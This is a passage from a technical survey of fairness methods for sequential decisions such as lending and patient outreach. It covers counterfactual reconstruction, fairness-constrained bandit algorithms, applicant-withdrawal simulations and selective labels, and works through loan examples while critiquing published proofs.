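Both methods have also been applied to data from PowerED, a study of 207 patients at risk of harm from opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, a reinforcement learning system assigned each patient a short automated call, a longer automated call or a 20-minute call with a counsellor. Counsellors' time was scarce, so the system had to prioritise the patients who needed it most. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons. A system that relies on reported pain could therefore give Hispanic patients fewer counsellor calls, even if it does not use ethnicity as an input.

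Zhang and colleagues used the records to train new policies and estimated how unfair each would be:

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses S | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Omits S | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Additive noise | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Rank matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

For education, rank matching reduced unfairness from 0.45 to 0.11, but just omitting education reduced it to 0.17. For sex, omission did better than reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have had little effect on patients' pain scores, so reconstruction mostly added estimation error.

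For instance, in the borrower example, suppose S has no effect on scores, and someone would have a score of 640 in either group. By chance, the sample average is 6 points higher in s+ than in s−. If the person is in s−, their reconstructed state is (646, 640), with an average of 643. If they are in s+, it is (640, 634), with an average of 637. A threshold of 640 on the average then leads to different decisions, whereas a classifier that used only the recorded score would make the same decision in both cases.

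The study provides little evidence about how much fairness reduces total reward. Every policy, including random decisions, had an estimated total reward between 56.9 and 57.5, and the differences between policies were about the same size as the variation between repeated runs.

The unfairness scores also rely on estimated counterfactuals, because nobody knows what a patient's pain scores would have been in another group. Zhang and colleagues estimated them by rank matching, the same procedure that produced their policy's inputs. Like Hu and colleagues' evaluation in their own simulator, this test can miss a mistake that affects both the policy and its evaluation. Suppose the bank wrongly believes that the first-round average for s+ is 690. It reconstructs the borrower's score of 630 as 710 in s+, although the true score there is 670. When it tests its policy on a member of s+ with a score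 of 710, it reconstructs 630 for s−. The two states match, so the measured unfairness in that round is zero.

Wang and colleagues had earlier analysed the same study with a different model of the counterfactuals. They reported an unfairness of 0.06 by education for the additive method, compared with 0.14 in the later analysis. The two analyses may also differ in other ways, but the gap is as large as many of the differences between methods in the table.

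Zhang and colleagues also built a simulation from the opioid data, in which the true counterfactuals were available. For education, sex and age, rank matching was the fairest method apart from random decisions, but some simpler methods were fairer for ethnicity. In a separate study of 1,565 medical interns, omitting sex gave an unfairness of 0.07, and the two reconstruction methods gave 0.05 and 0.06.

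### Enforcing only some paths

The methods so far remove the influence of S along every arrow into a person's features. To permit some of that influence, the bank has to use the switched value of S along the unfair arrows and the person's actual group along the others.

In the borrower example, S affects the score twice. The arrow S → X₁ produces the 40-point gap in round 1, and S → X₂ lowers the prediction for s− by another 10 points, perhaps because other lenders treat the group worse. The borrower's reconstructed score in round 2 depends on which arrows count as unfair:

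| Unfair arrows | Calculation | Score with unfair arrows set to s+ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 260 + 0.6 × 670 + 12 | 674 |
| S → X₁ only | 250 + 0.6 × 670 + 12 | 664 |
| S → X₂ only | 260 + 0.6 × 630 + 12 | 650 |
| Neither | 250 + 0.6 × 630 + 12 | 640 |

If only S → X₁ is unfair, the reconstructed state in round 2 is (664, 640). If the borrower had belonged to s+ in every respect, the state would have been (674, 650). The remaining 10-point difference in each score is the influence of S that the constraint permits. The bank needs to know S to calculate these states, but the policy doesn't take S as an input.

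If the graph contains a recanting witness, the calculation can still continue, because additive noise or rank matching gives the witness's value for each person under both s+ and s−. The answer then depends on an assumption that may be impossible to confirm from the records.

The method holds past decisions fixed, so it needs a further change to handle paths that run through them. If the loan officers would have approved the borrower with a score of 670, the loan would have raised the s+ score in round 2 from 674 to 694. But if the officers' decisions were partly random, the bank could not determine the noise behind a recorded refusal. It could calculate only the probability of each score, and would also need a model of how the officers made decisions. Wang and colleagues object that the definition of fairness would then depend on the old decision rule.

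A stricter alternative requires the policy to make the same decision whatever the earlier decisions had been. This would prevent old refusals from affecting new decisions. But a bank would also have to ignore any real improvement in a borrower's credit that came from an earlier loan, so the best policy that meets this requirement would earn less.

### Equal status after people respond

Even if a person would get the same decision in either group, its consequences may differ. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore constrains the person's later status, such as their ability to repay a loan. It requires that, after the person has responded to the prediction, this status would have the same distribution whichever group they belonged to.

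In the main model, people improve their underlying characteristics in whatever direction raises the prediction fastest. Suppose a person's status would be 6 under s+ and 4 under s−. A counterfactually fair predictor gives both versions of the person the same prediction and the same incentive to improve. If each improves by 2, their statuses become 8 and 6, still 2 apart.

For linear causal models, Zuo and colleagues found a predictor that closes the gap by including the square of the status the person would have in the other group. A square rises faster at higher values, so the version of the person in s− has a stronger incentive to improve. With the right coefficient, each person's status rises by their status in the other group, plus a constant that is the same for both groups. Ignoring the constant, the status becomes 4 + 6 = 10 in s− and 6 + 4 = 10 in s+. Using half that coefficient would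 halve the gap.

This predictor is not counterfactually fair, because it generally gives the two versions of a person different predictions. In a simulation with 1,000 people and ten features, it removed the gap in later status and was about as accurate as a predictor with no fairness constraint. The unconstrained predictor and a counterfactually fair one left the gap unchanged.

Zuo and colleagues also give a path-specific version. It switches only the features that lie on an unfair path and keeps the rest at their observed values. If a feature lies on both a fair and an unfair path, the method switches it entirely, so it can't separate paths that share a feature.

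Their guarantee covers a single response, and using the same predictor again can reopen the gap. After the first response, both versions of the person have a status of 10, but S still adds 2 points to status in s+. The version in s− must therefore have better underlying characteristics. Its status would be 12 in the other group, while the status of the version in s+ would be 8. If each version's status again rises by what it would be in the other group, the version in s− reaches 22 and the version in s+ reaches 18. The gap is now 4 points in the opposite direction, and a third round would widen it to 12. To keep the statuses equal, a lender would have to drop the squared term once the gap closed.

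## Learning the constraint while making decisions

Most of the methods so far start from past records, a causal model or a simulator. A lender offering a new kind of loan has no records of its outcomes and can learn about them only by making loans. Researchers study this as a contextual bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), whose payouts a gambler discovers by playing. In each round, a new person arrives, and the learner sees their features, makes a decision, and then sees the result of only that decision.

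### Regret and violation

Fairness in this line of work concerns the result of a decision. Let r be the chance that a decision succeeds for an applicant, and r′ the chance that the same decision would have succeeded if S had been different. The decision is fair to the applicant if |r − r′| is at most a threshold τ. Two totals measure how well the learner does:

- Regret adds up, over all rounds, the success chance of the best fair decision minus that of the chosen decision.
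- Cumulative violation adds up the amounts by which |r − r′| exceeds τ. Fair decisions count as zero.

At first the learner doesn't know which decisions are fair or successful, so it can't expect to keep both totals at zero. The usual goal is for both to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that their averages per applicant approach zero.

Suppose that all applicants at a bank branch belong to s+ and are otherwise alike. The branch offers two loans, and a loan succeeds if the borrower repays it. Loan A comes with an adviser, and 75% of borrowers repay. If the same people belonged to s−, only 12.5% would repay, because the advisers serve that group badly. Loan B has no adviser, and 50% would repay in either group. If τ is 12.5 percentage points, loan B is fair and loan A exceeds the limit by 50 points. Each loan A adds 0.5 to the violation but lowers regret by 0.25, because it succeeds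 more often than loan B, the best fair loan.

Since r and r′ refer to the same decision, the constraint does not restrict how S affects the choice between decisions. If two loans each had the same success rate in both groups, but one loan had a higher rate than the other, a bank could give the better loan to s+ and the worse one to s− without violating the constraint. This would increase the bank's regret, but to forbid the practice, the bank would also have to limit the direct effect of S on its decisions.

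### Staying fair in every round

Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, require every single decision to be fair with high probability. Their setting is online recommendation, where the result might be a purchase. In each round, their algorithm, F-UCB, takes four steps:

1. Estimate from past results how much S changes the result of each possible decision.
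2. Add a margin for estimation error, √(8 log(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of relevant observations and δ is the accepted chance of a mistake.
3. Keep only the decisions for which the estimate plus the margin is at most τ.
4. Choose the remaining decision with the highest reward that the data still make plausible. This rule favours decisions that the learner has rarely tried.

The algorithm is difficult to start. If δ is 0.05 and τ is 0.1, a decision with an estimated effect of zero passes step 3 only after about 2,400 observations, and until then the algorithm has nothing to choose from. Huang and colleagues assume that there is a safe policy, one that is fair in every round, but the algorithm does not use it. Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025) point out in *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints* that the set of permitted decisions could be empty in early rounds unless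 the learner knows a safe policy. Even knowing one may not be enough. Refusing everyone a loan is safe if a refusal affects both groups alike, but then the learner gets no data on granted loans.

The regret bound of Huang and colleagues grows with the square root of the number of rounds, multiplied by 2/(τ − Δ₀) + 1, where Δ₀ is the largest unfairness of the safe policy. With τ at 0.1, this factor is 21 if the safe policy is perfectly fair, 41 if Δ₀ is 0.05 and 201 if it is 0.09. Huang and colleagues define regret relative to the best policy, fair or unfair. The bound can't hold in general under that definition, because a learner that always chose loan B would fall 0.25 further behind loan A in every round. The bound makes sense only if regret is measured against the best fair policy.

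A causal graph reduces how much the learner has to explore. If ten binary variables are relevant to the reward, the learner has 1,024 combinations to learn about. If the graph shows that four of the variables contain all the information about the reward, the learner has only 16, and the regret bound is eight times smaller.

Huang and colleagues tested F-UCB on simulated email advertising over 5,000 rounds. They compared it with UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, and with D-UCB, a version of their own method without the fairness constraint:

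| τ | Unfair decisions, UCB | Unfair decisions, D-UCB | Unfair decisions, F-UCB | Regret, F-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,030 | 3,473 | 0 | 392 |
| 0.3 | 482 | 739 | 0 | 355 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 47 | 0 | 314 |

The zeros are hard to reconcile with the published formula. With the experiments' value of δ, the margin is still at least 0.165 after 5,000 rounds, so at a threshold of 0.1 it would have excluded every decision. The experiments must have used smaller margins or had some other source of fair decisions.

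If S affects an applicant's other features, r′ may be unidentifiable. Huang and colleagues then bound r′ by the best and worst results over all values of the affected features. For example, if S affects credit, and a loan succeeds for 90% of people with good credit and 50% of those with poor credit, r′ could be anywhere between 50% and 90%, a range too wide to show that the loan meets a limit of 10 points.

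*Identifying Best Fair Intervention* (2021) has a related goal, finding the best single decision among those that are counterfactually fair.

### A price on unfairness

Chen and colleagues allow some unfair decisions and limit their total. They assume a logistic model, in which the chance of success depends on a weighted sum of features with unknown weights. The same weights apply if S changes, so the learner can predict r′ without observing it. Their formula switches S but keeps the applicant's other recorded features fixed, so it counts only the direct influence of S on the result and permits any influence through credit.

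Each round has five steps:

1. Estimate the weights from past results, and collect all the weights that fit the data almost as well.
2. From these, select the most optimistic weights, those that promise the highest chance of success for some decision.
3. Score each decision as its predicted chance of success minus φ × (predicted unfairness − τ), and choose the highest score. The number φ acts as a price on unfairness and starts at zero.
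4. Change the price by ρ/√T times the amount by which the chosen decision's predicted unfairness exceeds τ. The price falls if the decision is within the limit, and always stays between 0 and ρ.
5. Observe the result.

This is a primal-dual method: the "primal" part chooses decisions and the "dual" part adjusts the price.

The learner does not need to know any fair decision in advance, but the theory requires Slater's condition, which means that for every applicant, some policy, possibly a random one, has expected unfairness below τ by a fixed positive margin. The learner must set ρ to at least 2 divided by this margin, so it needs some idea of how large the margin is. Unfairness can't be negative, so the margin can't exceed τ, and the condition rules out τ = 0. The F-UCB bound has the same limitation, because its factor becomes infinite when the safe policy has no slack.

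Chen and colleagues' theorem states that regret and violation both grow roughly as √T. But Huh, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* that the proof bounds a signed sum, in which slack in fair rounds offsets violations in unfair ones.

The cumulative violation without offsetting can be much larger than the signed total. Suppose the branch has 10,000 applicants and already knows exactly how both loans work. Slater's margin is 0.125, so ρ is at least 16. At ρ = 16, each loan A raises the price by 0.08 and each loan B lowers it by 0.02. The first five applicants get loan A, which brings the price to 0.4, where both loans have a score of 0.55. From then on, the branch gives loan A to one applicant in five, because four fair B loans offset one unfair A loan. The signed total never exceeds 3, but about 2,000 applicants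 get the unfair loan, and the cumulative violation without offsetting is about 1,000.

### How the learner can reach zero violation

Chen and colleagues show that the learner can bring the signed total to zero by aiming for a stricter threshold, τ − ε, which lowers the total by ε in every round. If the original bound is C√T, an ε slightly above C/√T is roughly enough. For C = 1, that is about 0.1 over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000. However, ε must stay below Slater's margin.

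The stricter threshold lowers expected reward per round by at most ε divided by the margin. If ε shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows, the total loss still grows only as √T, but a fixed ε can cause the same loss in every round. For the branch, an ε of 0.01 lowers the share of applicants who get loan A from 20% to 18.4%, which means 40 fewer repaid loans. The cumulative violation then counts as zero, although about 1,840 applicants still get the unfair loan.

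In the simulations, the learner chose among 20 options in each of up to 10,000 rounds, and at least 12 options were always fair. Chen and colleagues also measured a penalised regret, which gives no credit for the results of unfair decisions. Their method had a much lower penalised regret than two algorithms without a constraint. With τ at 0.2 and ε at 0.14, the penalised regret almost stopped growing after round 6,000, so unfair decisions had become rare by then. However, this version had slightly more total violation than the one without ε. In another test, setting ε equal to τ led to many violations because no decision could meet the stricter threshold.

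### When results reveal nothing about the other group

Suppose the branch does not know whether loan A would succeed for 75% or 12.5% of its applicants if they belonged to s−. All of its applicants belong to s+, so it sees the same results in both cases and makes the same decisions. If it gives loan A to 3,000 of 9,000 applicants, it loses 1,500 repaid loans if loan A was fair and accumulates a violation of 1,500 if it was not. Giving loan A to more applicants would reduce the possible regret but increase the possible violation.

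Huh and colleagues use these numbers to prove that for every policy, either the regret in the first case or the violation in the second is at least one sixth of the number of rounds. The example satisfies the stated assumptions of the 2025 theorem, including Slater's condition, so the √T bounds can't hold in general, even for the signed violation. The theorem's proof assumes that predictions of r′ improve as fast as predictions of r, because both use features from the same set of possible values. But the branch never sees a member of s−, so its predictions of r′ for loan A do not improve.

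A learner must therefore meet a coverage condition, which requires that the people and decisions it observes provide information about every weight in the model. The branch could meet this condition by lending to some members of s−.

### Separate limits on direct, indirect and spurious effects

Effects of S along different paths can cancel out, so a limit on the overall effect can miss them. If an adviser's treatment raises the success rate of s+ by 10 points and differences in credit lower it by 10, the overall effect is zero. *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Tian and Quinn, 2026) separates the direct effect of S on the result, the indirect effect through features such as credit, and the spurious effect, which comes from common causes. For example, if one group is older on average and older people repay more often, S and repayment are associated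 even if S doesn't affect repayment.

Each effect can have its own long-term constraint. A bank could set a strict limit on the direct effect and a loose one on the indirect effect, which comes close to a path-specific constraint. But the three categories of effect do not distinguish between mediators, so the bank couldn't permit influence through income but forbid it through postcode.

The 2026 method does not require Slater's condition, which is particularly useful with several constraints because the condition requires a single policy with slack on all of them. Regret and violations still grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For the logistic model, computation per round is constant, whereas the 2025 algorithm takes longer as past results accumulate.

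According to Huh and colleagues, the method instead relies on forced exploration and a strong coverage condition, under which each decision must by itself provide information about every weight. If the bank offered one of its loans only to homeowners, it could not learn from that loan's results how home ownership matters. Huh and colleagues require only that the decisions together provide this information, so the bank could learn it from the results of other loans.

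### The cost of exploration

Even with coverage, Huh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee that regret plus violation grows more slowly than T^(2/3). In the worst case, the only way to learn whether a promising decision is fair is to give some people a decision already known to be poor. Doing this for n people adds an amount proportional to n to regret plus violation. The remaining uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n and adds about T/√n over all rounds. The two amounts are equal when n is T^(2/3).

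Their first algorithm makes random decisions for a fixed number of rounds and then estimates the weights. After that, it rules out only the decisions that the data have shown to be unfair and chooses the most promising of the rest, whereas F-UCB considers only decisions that the data have shown to be fair. Their second algorithm checks how uncertain its predictions are for each new applicant and explores again when necessary. Both of their algorithms achieve the T^(2/3) rate up to logarithmic factors, and slack in fair rounds does not offset violations in other rounds.

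The constants in the theorem are very large. In the easiest of Huh and colleagues' main simulated settings, the bound for the first algorithm would exceed the number of rounds, and so be uninformative, until there had been more than 100 million rounds. In the experiments, which lasted 10,000 rounds, the researchers used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. Both algorithms had less violation and lower penalised regret than the two methods from Chen, Tian and Quinn. But the comparison replaced the 2026 method's separate limits with a single limit on the overall effect, so it did not test how well that method controls individual paths. The first algorithm also had an advantage because the researchers set the length of its exploration using the true weights and all future applicants, which no bank could know.

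### Early and late applicants

Slow growth in the total means that the average violation falls, while the total itself may keep rising:

| Rounds | Total if the bound is C√T | Average | Total if the bound is CT^(2/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10C | 0.1C | 22C | 0.22C |
| 10,000 | 100C | 0.01C | 464C | 0.046C |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000C | 0.001C | 10,000C | 0.01C |

If the actual total violation followed C√T throughout, the first quarter of applicants would bear half of it. The 100th applicant would face a violation of about 0.05C, and the 10,000th about 0.005C.

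The algorithms tend to disadvantage early applicants. In the 2025 method, the penalty on unfairness starts at zero, so the first decisions ignore fairness. Huh and colleagues' first algorithm makes all of its random decisions at the start. If it explored for 464 of 10,000 rounds, about the first 5% of applicants would get a loan chosen at random, regardless of what suited them.

The bound limits the total violation but not how it is distributed among applicants. With C = 1, a total of 100 over 10,000 rounds could mean a violation of 0.5 for each of the first 200 applicants, each of the last 200, or each of 200 people with a rare combination of features. A bank that cares about the distribution would need a separate limit, such as one on the violation in any one month or for any one type of applicant.

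### When the same person comes back

The average improves because each applicant is a new draw from the same distribution, and earlier decisions do not change who arrives next. What the bank learns from one applicant therefore still applies to the next. Chen and colleagues (2025) leave changing distributions to future work.

Suppose a change in how loans work forces the bank to start learning again every 100 rounds. With a bound of 10C for each period, the total over 10,000 rounds could be 1,000C instead of 100C. The average per round would stay at 0.1C however long the bank continued.

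When applicants return, early unfairness can also persist in their credit records, as it did at the first bank. If the constraint keeps credit as recorded, as Chen and colleagues' 2025 formula does, the total violation does not include this later harm.

Low regret is also much less meaningful, because regret compares decisions only for the applicants who actually arrive. Suppose the second bank earns 1 on a loan to someone with good credit and loses 0.2 on a loan to someone with poor credit, regardless of group. A learner that maximises each round's earnings will lend only to people with good credit, and will have no regret and never violate the constraint. In the long run, 67% of applicants will have good credit and the bank will earn 0.67 per applicant. If the bank lent to everyone, it would have positive regret in every round, but 83% of applicants would eventually have good credit and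 it would earn 0.80 per applicant. Lending to everyone would also shrink the credit gap faster.

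## When people, data and dynamics change with the decisions

To know a lending rule's long-term effects, a bank has to predict how people will respond to it. The simulation-based methods assume that a new classifier changes only the decision rule. Under this assumption, a loan may change someone's credit, but the effect is the same whichever classifier the bank uses. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, identify the assumption as common to earlier work on long-term fairness, including Hu and Zhang's.

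For two rounds, each product in Hu and Zhang's formula is

P(x₁ | s+) · P(y₁ | x₁, s−) · P(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · P(Y₂ = 1 | x₂, s−),

and the assumption can fail in three places:

- The decision factors, P(y₁ | x₁, s−) and P(Y₂ = 1 | x₂, s−), take it for granted that everyone applies in every round. People may stop applying if the bank keeps refusing people like them.
- The transition factor, P(x₂ | x₁, y₁), depends on how loans turn out, which the bank sees only for people it approved.
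- The first factor, P(x₁ | s+), describes the applicants at the start. Once the classifier has been in use for a while, the bank has different applicants.

The studies that document these problems compare group averages, such as mean wealth or approval rates. None of them measures a path-specific effect, so the consequences for the formula are inferred from their results.

### When people stop applying

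In round 1, everyone applies to the second bank, which approves 62% of s+ and 50% of s−. Suppose that people hear about these rates, and that each group's application rate in round 2 is 50% plus half of its round-1 approval rate. Then 81% of s+ and 75% of s− apply. The bank approves 60.8% and 53.6% of these applicants, the same rates as when everyone applies in round 2. But 49.2% of all members of s+ and 40.2% of all members of s− now get a loan, so the gap is 9.0 percentage points instead of 7.2.

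The formula would need another factor to be correct: the chance that a person applies, which depends on how the bank treated everyone else in the group. Someone from s− who got a loan in round 1 is still less likely to apply again, because the bank refused so many others. A causal model that describes one applicant at a time has no arrow for this effect. The application rates also change with the classifier. If the bank had approved everyone in round 1, everyone would apply in round 2. Someone also has to decide whether the new path, from group membership through other people's refusals to a person's own application, is fair.

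Palit and colleagues' simulator, Eutopia, includes this kind of response. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on a standard income dataset in which men are better off. A repaid loan raises the borrower's wealth by 17% of the loan, while defaults and refusals leave it unchanged. Each group applies at the rate

λ = f(relative wealth) + 0.3 × Σ e^(−2 × time since approval),

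where the sum runs over the group's past approvals. Each approval adds 0.3 to the rate, and most of this fades within one unit of time. Refusals add nothing. The first term rises with the group's wealth relative to the population's. If men's mean wealth is 10% above the overall mean and women's is 10% below, the first term is 1.5 times as large for men.

Wealth therefore leads to applications, applications to loans, and loans to more wealth. When the simulated lender approved everyone, men's mean wealth grew about ten times as much as women's.

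### Why adding variables may not help

Palit and colleagues give two reasons why adding the chance of applying to the model's state does not restore a model in which the future depends only on the state and the decision. A lender sees who applies, but not how likely each person was to apply. And a group that stops applying no longer generates data, so two policies could affect that group differently yet produce identical records for the lender. The state would have to include the policy itself to distinguish them, which standard learning methods can't handle.

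This argument is stronger for real lenders than for Eutopia. Eutopia's simulated lender sees each group's application rate and mean wealth, and applications follow a fixed rule based on past approvals and wealth. A model whose state covered the whole population could therefore describe Eutopia with fixed equations. Those equations would not be enough if people responded to a policy before it made any decisions, for example if news about a new classifier discouraged one group from applying.

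### Who gets loans in Eutopia

Palit and colleagues compared two goals for a lender: equality of opportunity, which concerns approval rates among creditworthy applicants, and equality of outcome, which concerns the groups' mean wealth. The lender pursued each goal by reducing the difference between the groups, improving the figure for the worse-off group, or increasing the sum of the two groups' figures. The main learning algorithm accounted for how its policy would affect applications.

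| Goal | Profit, millions | Final wealth gap (13 at the start) | Never got a loan, men / women | Loans per person, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, difference | 7.4 | 1,087 | 24% / 21% | 318 / 80 |
| Opportunity, worse-off group | 6.7 | 208 | 26% / 15% | 231 / 191 |
| Opportunity, sum | 6.8 | 535 | 25% / 17% | 265 / 152 |
| Wealth, difference | 1.3 | 72 | 0% / 0% | 243 / 227 |
| Wealth, difference, fixed penalty | 4.9 | 47 | 1% / 1% | 174 / 161 |

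Under equality of opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan. Women also applied less and less. The share of women who got a loan in each 200-step episode peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to between 2% and 5%, while the share of men rose to between 9% and 12%.

In the first row of the table, the groups' final approval rates were only one percentage point apart, but men had made 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. The constraint covered only decisions about applicants, so it did not help people who had stopped applying.

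Targeting wealth was not a reliable remedy either. When the lender tried to raise the worse-off group's wealth or the sum, women ended up far ahead of men, by 3,082 and 1,956. The last row of the table, which is the headline result, uses a penalty weight that the researchers fixed in advance. They tested the version with an adjustable weight under stronger feedback. When they doubled the effect of loans on wealth and applications, the average gap per run rose from 252 to 1,201, with large differences between runs. (These averages ignore which group was ahead, so they are higher than the 72 in the table.)

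It is also unclear whether a lender needs an algorithm that anticipates people's responses. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that doesn't anticipate them, reached a wealth gap of 8 and a profit of 5.3 million when set to reduce that gap. Palit and colleagues preferred a different baseline because soft actor-critic used nearly the same cutoff for most fairness goals.

The simulation is far from real lending in other ways. Its borrowers take out hundreds of loans, their wealth never falls, and their risk of default never changes. The simulation shows that withdrawal can defeat a constraint on decisions, but its numbers are not forecasts.

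### When the bank sees only the loans it made

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call outcomes that are visible only after a particular decision selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a fairness gap can be zero when measured only among approved people, even if the true gap is not. Equality of opportunity is the extreme case, because the approval rate among approved people is 100% in both groups, however many good applicants the bank refused.

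A bank can instead train a predictor to fill in the missing outcomes. For the gap in the share of each group who would repay, this gives

measured gap = true gap + r₊ε₊ − r₋ε₋,

where r is a group's refusal rate and ε is the average amount by which the predictor overestimates repayment among refused members of that group.

In round 1, the second bank refuses 38% of s+ and 50% of s−. If the predictor is 10 points too pessimistic about refused members of s− and correct about those of s+, the measured gap is 5 points too large. If it is 10 points too optimistic about refused members of both groups, the measured gap is 1.2 points too small, because the refusal rates differ. A training algorithm could therefore shrink the measured gap without shrinking the true one by changing whom it refuses.

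Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap stays within a limit if the measured gap is at most half the limit and the errors, weighted by refusal rates, add up to at most the other half. With a limit of 5 points, the second bank would meet the condition on errors if its average error were at most 2.8 points in each group.

The bank estimates the errors from people it approved, giving more weight to those whose features are common among the people it refuses. The estimate is better when there are more approved people and when they are more like the people refused. The method requires overlap, meaning that anyone the bank might refuse must have had some chance of approval under an earlier policy. A bank that has never lent to people with poor credit can't use the method for them.

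The printed proof has a flaw that a two-sided bound would repair. It bounds only how much the predictor overestimates repayment, then treats this as a bound on errors in both directions. If the predictor underestimated repayment by 20 points for refused members of s−, the bound could still be near zero, while the measured gap would be off by 10 points.

### Tests with hidden outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm, SELLF, penalises a measured gap above half the limit. It also discourages policies under which approved and refused people differ too much, so it makes some riskier loans in order to learn from them. They tested it in three simulations based on real data, with a limit of 0.05:

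| Setting | Gap, no fairness constraint | Gap, SELLF | Gap, comparison method that sees all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (equality of opportunity) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Bail (equal accuracy) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| School admission (equal qualification) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the lending simulation, three other fairness methods measured the gap only among approved people and ended with true gaps between 0.30 and 0.41. But fairness reduced SELLF's profit to about 60% below that of the unconstrained lender. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money, and SELLF finished with 1,246 while the unconstrained lender finished with 1,625. A version of SELLF that always refused the least promising applicants, and so violated the overlap condition, still had a gap of only 0.05.

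These results concern gaps between groups, but missing outcomes would also affect the transition factor in a path-specific effect, because next year's credit depends on whether the borrower repays. Even if past decisions used only recorded information, ruling out hidden confounding, the bank would know this factor only for the kinds of people it had approved. A classifier that closes an inherited gap often has to lend to people the bank used to refuse. A mistaken guess about them could leave part of the gap open, as in the earlier example of a faulty simulator.

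### Less data about one group

*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that such guesses are likely to be worse for groups that have had less access to credit. Suppose the bank has records of 400 borrowers from s+ and 25 from s−, and about half of each group repaid. The 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate is about 45% to 55% for s+ and 30% to 70% for s−. A cautious bank that judged applicants by the lower end of each interval would refuse more of those from s−, and would then have even fewer records of that group repaying.

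Lee and colleagues discuss the opposite rule, which approves an applicant if the upper end of the interval is above the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the bank would lend to members of s− and find out how many repay. This is a form of exploration, like the early decisions of the bandit algorithms. The bank would explore only in uncertain cases, and its tolerance for risk would determine how many it accepted.

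Their simulations cover ten quarters of lending, with all outcomes known in the first quarter. The exploration methods performed much like a policy without exploration. When the simulated data contained past discrimination or mismeasured outcomes, a different method, which also counts estimated gains and losses on refused loans, reduced the gaps with little or no loss of profit.

But the published formulas for that method are inconsistent. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1, refusing someone with a 90% chance of repaying is worth −0.8 in the definition of utility but +0.8 in the training objective. The second formula would give the bank almost no reason to prefer approving that person, so it is hard to tell what produced the improvement. Lee and colleagues describe the simulations as illustrations and do not claim to guarantee fairness.

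Exploration can also be unlawful or unacceptable. A court could hardly grant bail at random to learn who reoffends. Lee and colleagues warn that a lender may still face liability for individual decisions made while learning a policy that is better for a group overall.

### When the chosen balance goes out of date

Banks usually decide how much weight to give fairness by comparing classifiers on existing data. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine whether that choice still makes sense after each classifier has changed the population. They call a fairness weight dominated if, once the classifiers are in use, a higher weight would be at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them.

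A small weight can be dominated because a loan that breaks even today may lead to a profitable one later. Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with a five-sixths chance of repaying. If such an applicant repays, their chance of repaying the next loan might rise to 90%, which makes that loan worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. Lending today therefore adds an expected gain of 5/6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.33 in the next round. The original data do not include this gain, so the lender sets its threshold too high.

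Valdrighi and colleagues used the same credit scores as Liu and colleagues to simulate 500,000 applicants. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. They defined fairness as lowering the refusal rate of the group that was refused more often, which was Black applicants.

| Points gained by repaying | Dominated fairness weights | Score threshold for Black applicants at the lowest weight that is not dominated |
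|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

The best threshold for the lender on the original data was about 655. In these cases, a higher fairness weight would have benefited both the lender and Black applicants as a group.

The result depends on the definition of fairness. When the goal was to equalise refusal rates, the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population. Under this goal, with a gain of 75 points for repaying, the lender did best with no fairness weight.

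The analysis also covers only one response to the classifier and counts the lender's losses only after that response, so it leaves out the initial cost of lending below the break-even point. This cost is tiny for a small change in the threshold but may be substantial for a change of 100 points.

A lender that judged its classifier by accuracy could mistake harm to applicants for improvement. In another simulation, each default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points, and scores could never rise. As the fairness weight increased, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and the average chance of repaying among Black applicants fell. But the classifier became more accurate, because refusal was now the correct decision for more of these applicants. A profit-based measure showed no improvement.

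### What this means for a path-specific constraint

Valdrighi and colleagues let people's scores change but assume that the chance of repayment at each score stays the same. The change in scores corresponds to a change in the first factor of the path-specific formula when the bank recalculates from its current applicants.

The 5-point preference for s− is right for the original applicants, since it would close the second bank's inherited gap by round 5. If the bank keeps the preference after round 5, s− overtakes s+, and the share with good credit approaches 68% for s− and 65% for s+. Hu and Zhang's one-sided limit on long-term unfairness would not detect this new gap. The bank would have to measure the original gap again and end the preference once it had closed.

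### What monitoring can detect

Valdrighi and colleagues recommend monitoring after deployment but don't test a method. One method that follows from the formula is to check each factor against new records. The bank could compare each group's credit with what its simulator predicted. It could then check whether, among people with the same credit and the same decision, credit a year later matches the transition probabilities.

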